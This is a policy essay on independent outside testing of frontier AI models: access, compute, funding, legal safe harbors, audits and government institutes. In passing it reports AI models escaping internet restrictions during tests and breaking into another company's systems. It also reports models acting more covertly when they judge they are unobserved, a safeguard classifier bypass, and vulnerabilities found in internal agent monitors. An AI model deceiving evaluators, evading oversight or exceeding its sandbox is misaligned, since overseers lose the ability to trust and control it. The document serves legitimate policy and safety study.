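# Independent research capacity and frontier AI policy: model access, computing power, funding and legal protection for outside researchers

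## How evidence about frontier models reaches policymakers

Independent research on frontier AI is the testing and study of the most capable AI models by people who do not work for the companies that build them. Ministers and regulators decide who may use a new model and what safeguards it needs, and they rely on its developer for much of what they know about it. Outside researchers could check that information if they had access to the models, computing power, money and some protection from lawsuits and account bans. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether a shortage of these things or something else is holding policy back.

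### Models, tests and documents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change over time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive Washington think tank. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also build frontier models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

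An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes the methods of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has been building a testing team since November 2023. The cheapest method is to ask the model a large set of questions and have a second language model grade the answers against an expert's rubric. In an agent evaluation, testers give the model tools and a task with many steps. A common format is "capture the flag", where the model must break into a practice computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, which makes success easy to score. Red teaming is slower because specialists probe the model by hand to try to get harmful help from it. Uplift studies, which are the slowest, compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools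 such as internet search.

Automated tests take a few days to run, and a full assessment with experts can take several weeks. Even a full assessment is closer to a minimum estimate of a model's abilities than a maximum, because a model that fails a task may succeed with better prompts, better tools or some extra training. Partly for that reason, the AI Security Institute judged that the science of testing was not yet mature enough for an outside test to certify a model as safe.

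Developers report their results in a system card, which they publish with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages. It covers weapons-related knowledge, hacking, child safety, the model's tendency to mislead users or act recklessly, and a long list of capability scores. Separate subsections describe tests by outsiders. AISI tested hacking ability and safeguards, and the nonprofit METR tested how far the model could automate AI research. But in the *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. It engages outside evaluators under a framework that it wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules.

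A risk report is an argument rather than a set of results. The developer sets out how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, what evidence bears on each route, and why it judges the remaining danger acceptable. Anthropic's first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk from models acting against their developer's intentions was very low but not fully negligible. The company released it with an internal review and an independent one by METR. Reviewers can find gaps in such an argument without running any tests. METR (2026) later reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public text.

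The exact wording of these documents matters because few officials will read 300 pages. For 16 days, the executive summary of the June system card described the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low", while the section it summarised described the risk as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. By September, the company had raised its assessment from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

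### Who might check a developer's claims

University researchers answer to their universities and funders. They choose their own questions but usually have no more access to a model than any customer has. The nonprofit METR, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes, measures how much models can do on their own. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from AI agents working inside developers, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. Apollo Research, which Marius Hobbhahn co-founded in London, specialises in whether models deceive the people overseeing them. Staff of both groups helped write Brundage and colleagues' paper calling for regular audits of developers, so some of the people arguing for audits would probably carry them out.

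Commercial assessors are newer to this work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting company Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to take in embedded evaluators, outside staff who work within the company with much the same access as employees.

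The last two actors are government institutes. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology runs AISI. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI's official name has since changed, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. Its task is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and no permanent leader.

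### One claim, from test to decision

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. It gave Mythos 5, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small number of trusted partners. It sold Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block dangerous requests. This section follows one claim from the summary of the system card: the evidence suggests that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "is extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

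The evidence began with attempts to get past the classifiers by Anthropic's own staff, AISI, some other outside testers and participants in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for the flaws they report. Outsiders could first check the claim at this stage, when Anthropic controlled access to the model.

After the system card came out on 9 June, anyone could check whether its conclusion followed from its results. Repeating the tests is harder. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, acknowledges that replication may require a near-identical version of the model and full records, including exact prompts and scoring rules, and that both are often difficult to get.

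Release also let any customer attack the safeguards directly. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon did this and found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the US government. On 12 June, three days after release, the government put export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

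That closed the customer's route. The government had also not disclosed the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so outsiders could not weigh the reasons for it against the evidence.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic retested the finding and argued that it was minor because every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It also trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June. GovCon Wire quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on working with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

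Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) confirms the outline, including the 18 days Fable 5 was off the market. But the detailed account of the most important point, how serious the bypass was, comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in getting the model back on sale. Anthropic may well be right, and others could test its comparison with weaker models if they had Amazon's report. Still, a legislator who wanted to know whether the June order was an overreaction would have had little to go on besides the word of the company and the administration.

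In Britain two months earlier, by contrast, the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran and published its own tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. By 15 April two ministers had written to business leaders, asking that their boards discuss cyber risk and adopt basic protections. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), cited AISI's tests and gave "independently verified" assessment as the benefit of having such an institute. It did not mention that the simulated networks had no active defenders, so AISI could not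 say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Readers of the letter could find this caveat because AISI had published its work.

The American route has since become more formal but no more visible. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers may give the government early access to their most capable models, an arrangement that is nominally voluntary. Lawfare reported that the access window shrank from 90 days in the draft to 30 in the signed version. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised the detailed framework in August but did not release it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things the public did not know.

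### What research capacity consists of

Outside researchers need model access, computing power, funding and legal protection. Model access means having the permission and technical ability to use a model as deeply as a research question requires, from typing prompts to inspecting and retraining the model. Computing power means the chips, owned or rented, needed to run the tests. Funding pays for staff and equipment. Legal protection means that researchers who test in good faith will not be sued or lose their accounts for it. Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers and developers to provide this protection through safe harbors, which would cover researchers who follow set rules.

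Having plenty of one of these means rarely makes up for lacking another. Between 12 June and 1 July, an ordinary customer could not have tested Fable 5 with a grant of any size. A researcher with a grant and an account may still drop a study of safeguards if the developer's terms forbid attempts to break those safeguards. AISI's fuller assessments take so long that access starting a week before release leaves time for little beyond automated tests.

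A shortage of computing power can make a study's findings wrong, as well as limiting its size. In its simulated attacks, the AI Security Institute let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per attempt, and the model was still improving at that limit. A team limited to far fewer tokens would probably have underestimated how dangerous the model was, and might not have been able to detect the error from its own data.

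### Three kinds of independence

"Independent" can refer to an evaluator's methods, its money or its freedom to publish, and an evaluator may have one without the others.

Independence of method means that the evaluator decides what to test and how. The Frontier Model Forum lists three things outsiders do for developers: they confirm the developer's own tests, apply methods of their own choosing, or contribute expertise and labor. Only the second gives the outsider control over the method, but a developer could describe all three as third-party assessment.

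An evaluator is financially independent when its income does not depend on the developer it is judging. According to Kalkar and colleagues, outside evaluations currently happen mostly when a developer opts in or pays for them. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose financial ties and imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditing and industry.

Independence of publication means that researchers can release an unwelcome finding without the developer's consent. Some redaction is normal because companies have legitimate secrets, so METR tells its readers whether the public text omits anything important to its conclusions.

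Amazon's researchers chose their own methods for attacking Fable 5, but Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. CAISI is publicly funded and so does not depend on developers for money, but this does not guarantee its independence from the government of the day. It has stopped publishing its research, and its officials have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to former government officials cited by ABC News.

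### What "bottleneck" means

Calling research capacity the bottleneck of AI policy means that adding capacity would improve policy more than any other change. Other possible changes include laws that force developers to disclose more, officials with more expertise, better testing methods, and politicians who are more willing to act on what they already know. Policy improves when decisions fit the actual danger, so that governments restrict harmful models in time and leave harmless ones alone.

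This is a much stronger claim than saying that outside researchers lack resources. Someone could accept that they lack access and money but still expect more of both to change few decisions. The effect on decisions may also differ between countries, or between model access, computing power, funding and legal protection.

In the Fable 5 episode, a single outside finding led a government to act within three days, and hardly anyone was in a position to test it further. This suggests that a few additional capable teams would have helped a great deal. But the government already had the finding, and Anthropic points out that the industry had no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass is. More researchers might simply have sent the Commerce Department more bypasses that it could not rank. Research capacity was the bottleneck only if a second team with access to the model during those 18 days would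 have improved the decision more than an agreed severity scale or publication of the order would have.

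## Two cases for more outside research: many researchers, or a few with deep access

People who see research capacity as the bottleneck disagree about what kind is missing. Some want many more outsiders to be free to test the models companies have released. Others want a small number of vetted assessors to examine unreleased models, training records and internal procedures. Both arguments rest on checkable factual claims.

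### The case for many researchers

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith research on their models. The organisers included Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, Sayash Kapoor and Kevin Klyman. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, limits the argument for such protection to models already in public use, where a single flaw can affect millions of people.

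The case for many researchers starts from the claim that a general-purpose model can fail in more ways than any one team can foresee. In a conference talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre (2024) said that such systems have over a billion users and that new uses keep bringing new risks. Outside researchers have found, for example, that safeguards can fail when a user writes in a language with little text online. No developer is likely to employ skilled testers in every such language, or in every profession that relies on the model. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), points to thousands of specialists around the world who could help.

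This claim would be wrong if developers already knew about most of the flaws that outsiders report. A company that runs a bug bounty can do a rough check by counting how many reports describe flaws it had already found or heard about from someone else. A high share of duplicates would mean that each extra researcher adds little.

Longpre and his co-authors also argue that testing before release cannot be enough, because developers keep training models and adjusting their safeguards afterwards. Fable 5, for example, went back on sale in July 2026 with a new classifier, so the June system card described attacks on safeguards that Anthropic had since altered. Brundage and colleagues, who favour deep access, agree that an assessment's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Many scattered testers check a product more or less continuously, unlike a scheduled assessment. Anyone with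 an account could measure how much these changes matter by running the same tests every month and recording how far the results drift.

According to Stanford HAI, few companies encourage outsiders to test their systems, for fear of exposing flaws in their products. A developer's own staff have the same reason not to look too hard, or not to publish what they find. Inviting a few outsiders only partly solves the problem, since the company picks them. Longpre reported that researchers without connections to the leading companies feared losing their accounts and spoiling their chances of a job there. To test whether these motives affect what gets published, someone could compare how often insiders, invited testers and uninvited researchers publish unfavourable results about the same model. A safe harbor would protect a researcher's account but could do little to protect their job prospects.

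The argument's last premise is that a finding becomes reliable when a second team, with no stake in the first team's reputation, gets the same answer. Developers cite their own red teaming as evidence that their models are safe, but Stanford HAI objects that neither the government nor independent researchers can validate these results, because the companies do not release evaluations that others can reproduce. In principle, outside teams could easily test the premise by repeating a sample of the results in recent system cards and counting how many they can reproduce. If they could reproduce nearly all of them, the case for many researchers would be somewhat less urgent.

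Terms of service that forbid attempts to break a model's safeguards make the shortage worse, because a university researcher may obey them while a criminal will ignore them. Longpre and colleagues warn that honest researchers may therefore avoid studying the weaknesses that attackers are exploiting.

Their model for a better arrangement is computer security. Software companies have long had rules for reporting flaws, and Google alone pays more than $12 million a year in bounties, according to Longpre. In 2024 he could find nothing comparable for most AI flaws. A researcher who discovered an attack that worked on several companies' models had to find the right person's email address at each company, and some academics posted their findings on social media first to avoid being scooped. Broader outside research therefore requires both more researchers and somebody to receive their reports and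 identify the serious ones, which the Commerce Department had trouble doing with a single report in June 2026.

The case for many researchers is strongest for flaws that appear in the released product. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, found after several rounds of testing, is what one would expect from the premise about unforeseen failures. But no number of customer accounts lets researchers examine a model that the company has not released.

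### The case for a few assessors with deep access

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". Apollo Research and METR have made similar arguments and begun to do this kind of work.

Their central claim is that the worst risks may arise before a model is released to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apollo Research, argues that AI companies will first use their most advanced systems internally, where a model may write code, run experiments and help train its successor. In Apollo's examples, a model with the wrong goals could set up an unauthorised copy of itself or tamper with the next model's training. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Axios that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm" (*The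 people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

In 2025, the idea that serious harm could begin inside a developer was mostly a forecast. In 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The incident shows that serious harm can begin inside a developer, but not whether most of it will. A public register of incidents that records the stage at which each one started would answer that question within a few years.

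What happens inside a company also depends on its procedures, such as which AI agents its monitoring covers and who reads the alerts, and outside researchers can't discover these by prompting a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That one person could find these in three weeks supports the view that access can matter more than the number of researchers.

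Apollo Research's further, more speculative argument about training concerns scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a finished model could escape detection only if it were good at judging when it could safely misbehave and its reasoning were too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other circumstances. Earlier in training, one of these conditions might not yet hold, so signs of scheming might be visible for a while.

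Suppose a developer notices alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and responds with extra training on examples of nicer reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after many rounds the developer may have taught the model to stop writing the alarming passages without changing what it aims at. An assessor would find nothing wrong by looking only at the final version, but would have a chance of noticing the problem if they could also test intermediate versions, read the training data and go through a log of the developer's corrections.

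Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. It also concedes that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside the laboratory, so nobody knows how to test for one properly, even with perfect access. It is therefore asking for access partly to learn how to use it. Researchers could still test whether detection is easier during training by deliberately training a small model to scheme, then having one team examine its whole training history and another examine only the finished model.

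The second main claim is that much of the evidence is confidential for good reasons. Developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and a full description of a safeguard may help people break it. Training data and methods are also worth a lot to competitors. To show that no earlier version of a model had gamed its training, a developer would have to reveal some of its most valuable secrets. On this view, transparency has limits, and someone trustworthy has to examine the material in private and report a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless think that companies could and should publish more than they do. Assessors who have seen both the full and redacted versions of a report could help to determine how much has to stay secret.

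The third claim is that models may recognise tests and behave better during them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning that OpenAI's model o3 writes out before it acts. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, when they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Customers cannot run this experiment because they cannot edit a model's reasoning.

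Evaluators may also miss a model's awareness of being tested if they only read its reasoning. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal signals and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Apollo and AVERI conclude that evaluators should assume every test from the outside is distorted, and should get white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals.

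That conclusion slightly overstates the evidence. In the o3 experiment, either rate would have alarmed an evaluator, so the model's awareness of the test changed the measurement but didn't hide the problem. A more capable model might hide it completely. The best check would be to have two teams assess the same model, one with white-box access and one without, and see how often they disagree about whether it is safe to use.

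Advocates of deep access for a few researchers are also suspicious of developers' motives, but they draw a different conclusion. Apollo Research has the impression that the staff who work on a model's behaviour before release are rushed and short of resources. These staff have no commercial reason to search for problems that do not show in the product. Apollo proposes a specialist organisation that would build up the rare skills needed and apply them at several developers, whose training runs it could then compare. A loosely organised group of researchers could not easily do the same.

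### The comparison with financial auditing

The idea of reporting a conclusion while keeping the evidence private comes from accounting. A company's managers draw up its accounts, and an outside firm checks them against contracts, invoices and bank records that the public never sees. The firm then publishes an opinion on whether the accounts are fair, and investors rely on that opinion.

Brundage and colleagues want to apply this procedure to AI safety. The developer would make a claim, for instance that its monitoring covers every AI agent working inside the company. The auditor would inspect logs, interview staff, perhaps try to get an agent past the monitors, and then publish a finding. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four such claims that a developer should be able to make: that training did not reward the model for subverting its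 developers, that the model showed no tendency to do so in strong tests, that it never attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning about it would have been noticeable.

The comparison is most convincing as a reply to companies that say their secrets make outside assessment impossible. Those companies show confidential material to financial auditors, and chip factories handle the designs of competing clients. The comparison also explains who would want the service. One credible audit could serve hospitals and banks that are considering a frontier model but can seldom assess it alone, as well as insurers that cannot easily price the risk.

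The comparison with financial auditing fits less well in other respects. Accountants work to detailed standards that took decades to develop. AI auditors would have few, and Apollo Research admits that nobody can yet say how much corrective training is too much. Financial accounts cover a year that is over, whereas the model under audit may change next week. Evaluators also fear that a model may behave differently because it is being tested, a problem that accountants don't face with a ledger. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits rigorous enough to rule out deliberate deception by the company are not yet feasible.

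The largest difference between financial and AI auditing is that the law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, while AI developers can mostly still decline. Charnock and colleagues draw a parallel with on-site inspection of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers, but the inspectors in American banks and slaughterhouses are public officials with a legal right to be there. Brundage and his co-authors considered giving the job to governments but preferred private auditors under public supervision, because most governments find it hard to hire and keep enough experts and to adapt as quickly as the technology changes. Their approach makes sense only if that supervision exists, as it did in accounting long before anyone proposed the comparison with AI.

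### Where the two cases conflict

Some people belong to both camps. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote both the 2024 safe-harbor proposal and the 2026 paper on auditing. In September 2026 more than a hundred people, including Arvind Narayanan from the first camp and Charles Foster of METR, signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on embedding evaluators in AI companies. The letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), describes deep assessment as a complement to broader access for independent researchers, not a replacement for it. Hardly anyone, then, opposes either kind of research, but the conditions that make one work tend to rule out the other.

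Deep access has to be limited to a few people because some secrets are easy to carry away. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits into a few sentences, such as an algorithm. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them, but it cannot make an evaluator forget an algorithm. Each additional person who learns the algorithm therefore adds risk. Apollo's own publishing and security norms restrict sensitive information to as few people as is practical.

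The safeguards that Charnock and colleagues suggest for on-site assessors include background vetting, supervision, limits on what they may take off the premises, and cooling-off periods in their contracts. A professional assessor can accept these terms, but a journalist, or a doctoral student who has to publish to graduate, mostly could not. Even a generous arrangement involves few people. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, announces a team of six inside OpenAI for four months.

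A harder conflict is over what makes a finding trustworthy. Advocates of breadth believe a result when strangers can repeat it, but strangers can't do that when the result rests on confidential training records, so they have to trust the assessor. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter try to reduce the trust required. They insist that assessors control their own reports, reveal their methods and the limits of their access, and disclose disagreements among themselves. They also want each company to admit several organisations, which would restore a little of the competition between teams that breadth provides.

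Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have secrets to protect too. If a developer sees an evaluator's test questions, it can train the model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores become meaningless. So a good evaluator may be unable to publish the test, which is another obstacle to repeating it.

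Voluntary deep access also lets the company choose its assessors. Longpre and his colleagues complained in 2024 that only researchers selected by the companies had permission to test for many kinds of flaw. The problem is more serious with deep access, because the company decides which handful of people may see its most important evidence. An assessor who hopes to be invited back has some reason to soften criticism. The AI Evaluator Forum signatories want protection against retaliation and funding that continues after an unflattering report, but as long as access is voluntary, a developer can decline to renew it.

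Outsiders may be able to ease the conflict over secrecy by sending developers their tests instead of sending people. Apollo Research proposes that developers run an outsider's tests on intermediate versions of a model and return the transcripts, or use an outsider's instructions to scan training data and return only the scores. In principle, hundreds of university teams could take part without learning any algorithms. But they would have to trust the developer to run the tests faithfully, and they could not easily follow up a surprising result. Apollo thinks an evaluator would still need to see some of the raw data to get the instructions right.

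### What each side would have a legislator do first

Advocates of breadth want a safe harbor first. They originally asked companies to adopt one voluntarily, but by February 2025 a Stanford HAI brief called it "a top priority for policymakers". The shift is understandable, because leading companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems, and the brief judged that they had done so unevenly. A safe harbor law would need no new agency and little public money, and it would let researchers decide what to test.

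Advocates of deep access would start with the terms on which it is granted. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, warns that independent evaluators lack the time and access for rigorous tests and urges policymakers to standardise both. Apollo Research and AVERI propose that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what a developer's own staff needed to assess a model, unless the developer can show that the evaluators do not need it. The European Union could adopt this rule through guidance under its AI Act, and the United States could include it in the standards for AI that the government buys for high-stakes uses. Brundage and colleagues would also have governments set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, accredit or supervise them, and penalise negligent audits.

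A 2026 Illinois law, which Charnock and colleagues cite, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its provisions. Such an audit covers only what the provisions cover, so a legislator who wanted assessors to examine training or the internal use of unreleased models would have to include these in the law.

Apollo Research does not expect legislation on training data to arrive in time, so for now it is working towards voluntary access, starting with old training runs and small slices of data that a developer can share at little risk. This is probably the quickest way to develop the methods. It also lets developers decide who gets access, which was the original complaint of advocates of broader access in 2024.

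## Three cases that the problem lies elsewhere

Advocates of broad outside research and advocates of deep outside research agree that outsiders should test more and that this would improve policy. Many people doubt one of these claims. The developers' association thinks a company's staff are usually its best testers. Others would rather have the state do the testing. A third group says that governments already know enough to act, or that more testing will not make them act.

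### Developers as the main testers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the association's member companies use outside testers. It states that outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" a developer's internal work.

The argument begins with developers' knowledge of their own systems. A test score depends on the exact prompt, the scoring method and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. The developers know which version they are testing and how to get its best performance. They can repeat a test after every change and fix the problems they find. An outsider with a week's access may spend most of it learning things the developer's staff already know.

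Security is another concern. The Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information they need, and to show that they can protect it before they get it. Some of the most informative tests use a version of the model with fewer safeguards, and these tests can go wrong. In cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic has been investigating, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. AISI has also reported an incident from its tests of Mythos 5. Each additional organisation that runs a model with fewer safeguards adds to the chance of such a mistake.

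Finally, good assessors are scarce. According to the Forum, few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work on frontier models, and few people are both skilled at drawing out a model's abilities and expert in a field such as biology.

The Forum would therefore choose outside assessors to suit the task. An assessor confirming a developer's result might check whether the questions in a bioweapons test cover the laboratory steps that stop most people from making a weapon, or trace the reasoning from the test results to the decision to release. An assessor testing whether the result is robust would use different methods. Where the company lacks expertise, an outside specialist might design a test from scratch. A model far from any dangerous threshold may need only confirmation of the developer's results, while one close to a threshold may need new tests as well.

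Much of the reply to this view is in the Forum's own account of what outsiders catch. Repeating a test often exposes errors in how the developer ran it, and reviewers find arguments that treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Knowing a system well does not prevent these mistakes and may make them harder to see. For example, Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR had seen some unpublished material but knew far less about the models than Anthropic did.

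The other two premises are weaker as reasons for keeping testing in-house. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so a developer's own staff can lose control of a test too. Developers can also let auditors examine material without handing it over. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by Carly Tryens, published by AVERI, for auditors to work in enclaves, secure computing environments that limit what each side can see. As for scarcity, the Forum itself says that outside assessment cannot reach the necessary scale without a clear way to pay for it, which is a reason to spend more on assessors.

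The remaining disagreement is about who decides when an outside assessor is needed. Under the Forum's approach, the developer chooses the assessor and the timing and depth of the assessment. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rely entirely on tests by companies or by vendors they select, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund assessors. "Entirely" is too strong, given AISI's published tests. But a developer that believes its model is far from any threshold will see little need for outside help, and if it is wrong, nobody else may be able to notice.

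### Governments as the main testers

The Forum accepts that developers may lack the data and expertise to test in classified areas. To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which details are secret and which of those would make a difference. A government can give this information to its own staff, but it cannot share it with every company and university that wants to run the test.

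A government can also compel cooperation, so inspectors with a legal right of entry do not depend on a developer's goodwill for continued access. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) draws on nine audit regimes in high-risk industries to assess who should examine advanced AI. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the tests that matter most for safety, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Its reasons are that the risks are severe, the information is sensitive and developers' claims are expensive to verify. Private evaluators would do much of the remaining work under public oversight.

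Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* compares this with nuclear power. The United States created an independent regulator that could inspect plants and see proprietary information and, according to the article, did so without waiting for a meltdown. But until 1975 the same federal commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split it up partly because those jobs conflicted.

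The last argument for government is about legitimacy. A test can show that a model finds software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, but someone still has to decide whether the benefits justify that risk. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy abilities that affect national security. METR or a university department has no better claim to make that decision than Anthropic does, because none of them has to answer to voters for it, as a government does.

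The obvious reply is that few governments have the means. *Public vs Private Bodies* estimates that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for auditing, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. If a technical employee costs $250,000, CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill that would write the center into law and authorise its funding, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. A commentary on Federal News Network, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), agrees that government needs expertise and argues that the United States has been losing it.

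The government's power to compel companies is also limited. According to Transformer, the White House had no specific authority to block a model's release when it asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos. The White House also had a stake in the decision, since one of its reported worries was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers and supply the government at the same time. A government that buys frontier models and wants its own companies to stay ahead of foreign ones has interests that a tester should not have. CAISI's staff would find it hard to resist these pressures if they reported to the White House, even informally.

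Some of these defects are specific to the United States, not common to all governments. Britain's AISI has far more money than CAISI and has published its results. The case for public testing is strongest where a test depends on secrets that only the state holds, and weakest where the state would be judging its own suppliers or policies. Public testing also does not remove the need for outside researchers. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways to get tests written: by government, by government with contractors, by outsiders on grants, and by the companies. It proposes nine criteria for choosing who should develop a test, and argues for a market with accreditation and public tools. A government that followed this advice would probably pay for a good deal of outside research.

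### Testing as a substitute for regulation

Some critics think that even excellent evaluators would not improve policy much, and might make it worse. An adviser to ControlAI, a group that wants a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), makes the most radical version of this argument. In 2023 leading experts warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they still disagree about how likely that is and how to prevent it. The adviser argues that when experts disagree about whether a research programme could kill everyone, the people running it should have to prove that it will not.

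Evaluation puts the burden of proof on outsiders instead of developers. Developers carry on by default, and outsiders have to show that a particular model is dangerous before anyone stops it. A test that finds nothing doesn't prove that the model is safe, but the developer can proceed as though it did. Evaluation also takes up money and talented people that could have gone into campaigning for binding laws.

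Defenders of evaluation answer that legislators find it easier to require a test that already exists than to invent one. They point to American drug regulation. Companies once sold medicines without proving anything to a regulator. Congress tightened the rules in stages, and in 1962, after a disaster, it made manufacturers prove that new drugs worked. By then an agency existed that could check the proof. The adviser's claim that no company had ever had to change course because of an outside evaluation is also out of date, since Amazon's finding led to the June order against Fable 5.

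These replies do not refute the argument about burden of proof, because it is mainly about who should bear the risk while experts disagree, and no test can settle that. But the argument does not show that research capacity is unimportant. If developers had to prove their models safe, someone independent would have to judge the proof, which is harder than finding a single flaw. Short of an outright ban, reversing the burden would therefore increase the demand for qualified outsiders.

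### How developers and officials use the results

Anton Leicht is more sympathetic to evaluation but worries about its politics. *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, argues that alarming results can be good publicity for a developer. A finding that a model schemes also shows that it can plan, and a warning about hacking also shows its skill with software. Developers choose who gets access and which findings go into the system card. Evaluators want attention for their work, and a dramatic result makes nearly as good a headline whether the model misbehaves in 1% of trials or 50%. Developers and evaluators therefore both have reasons to favour tests of what a model can do over tests of what it tends to do, although the second kind may matter more.

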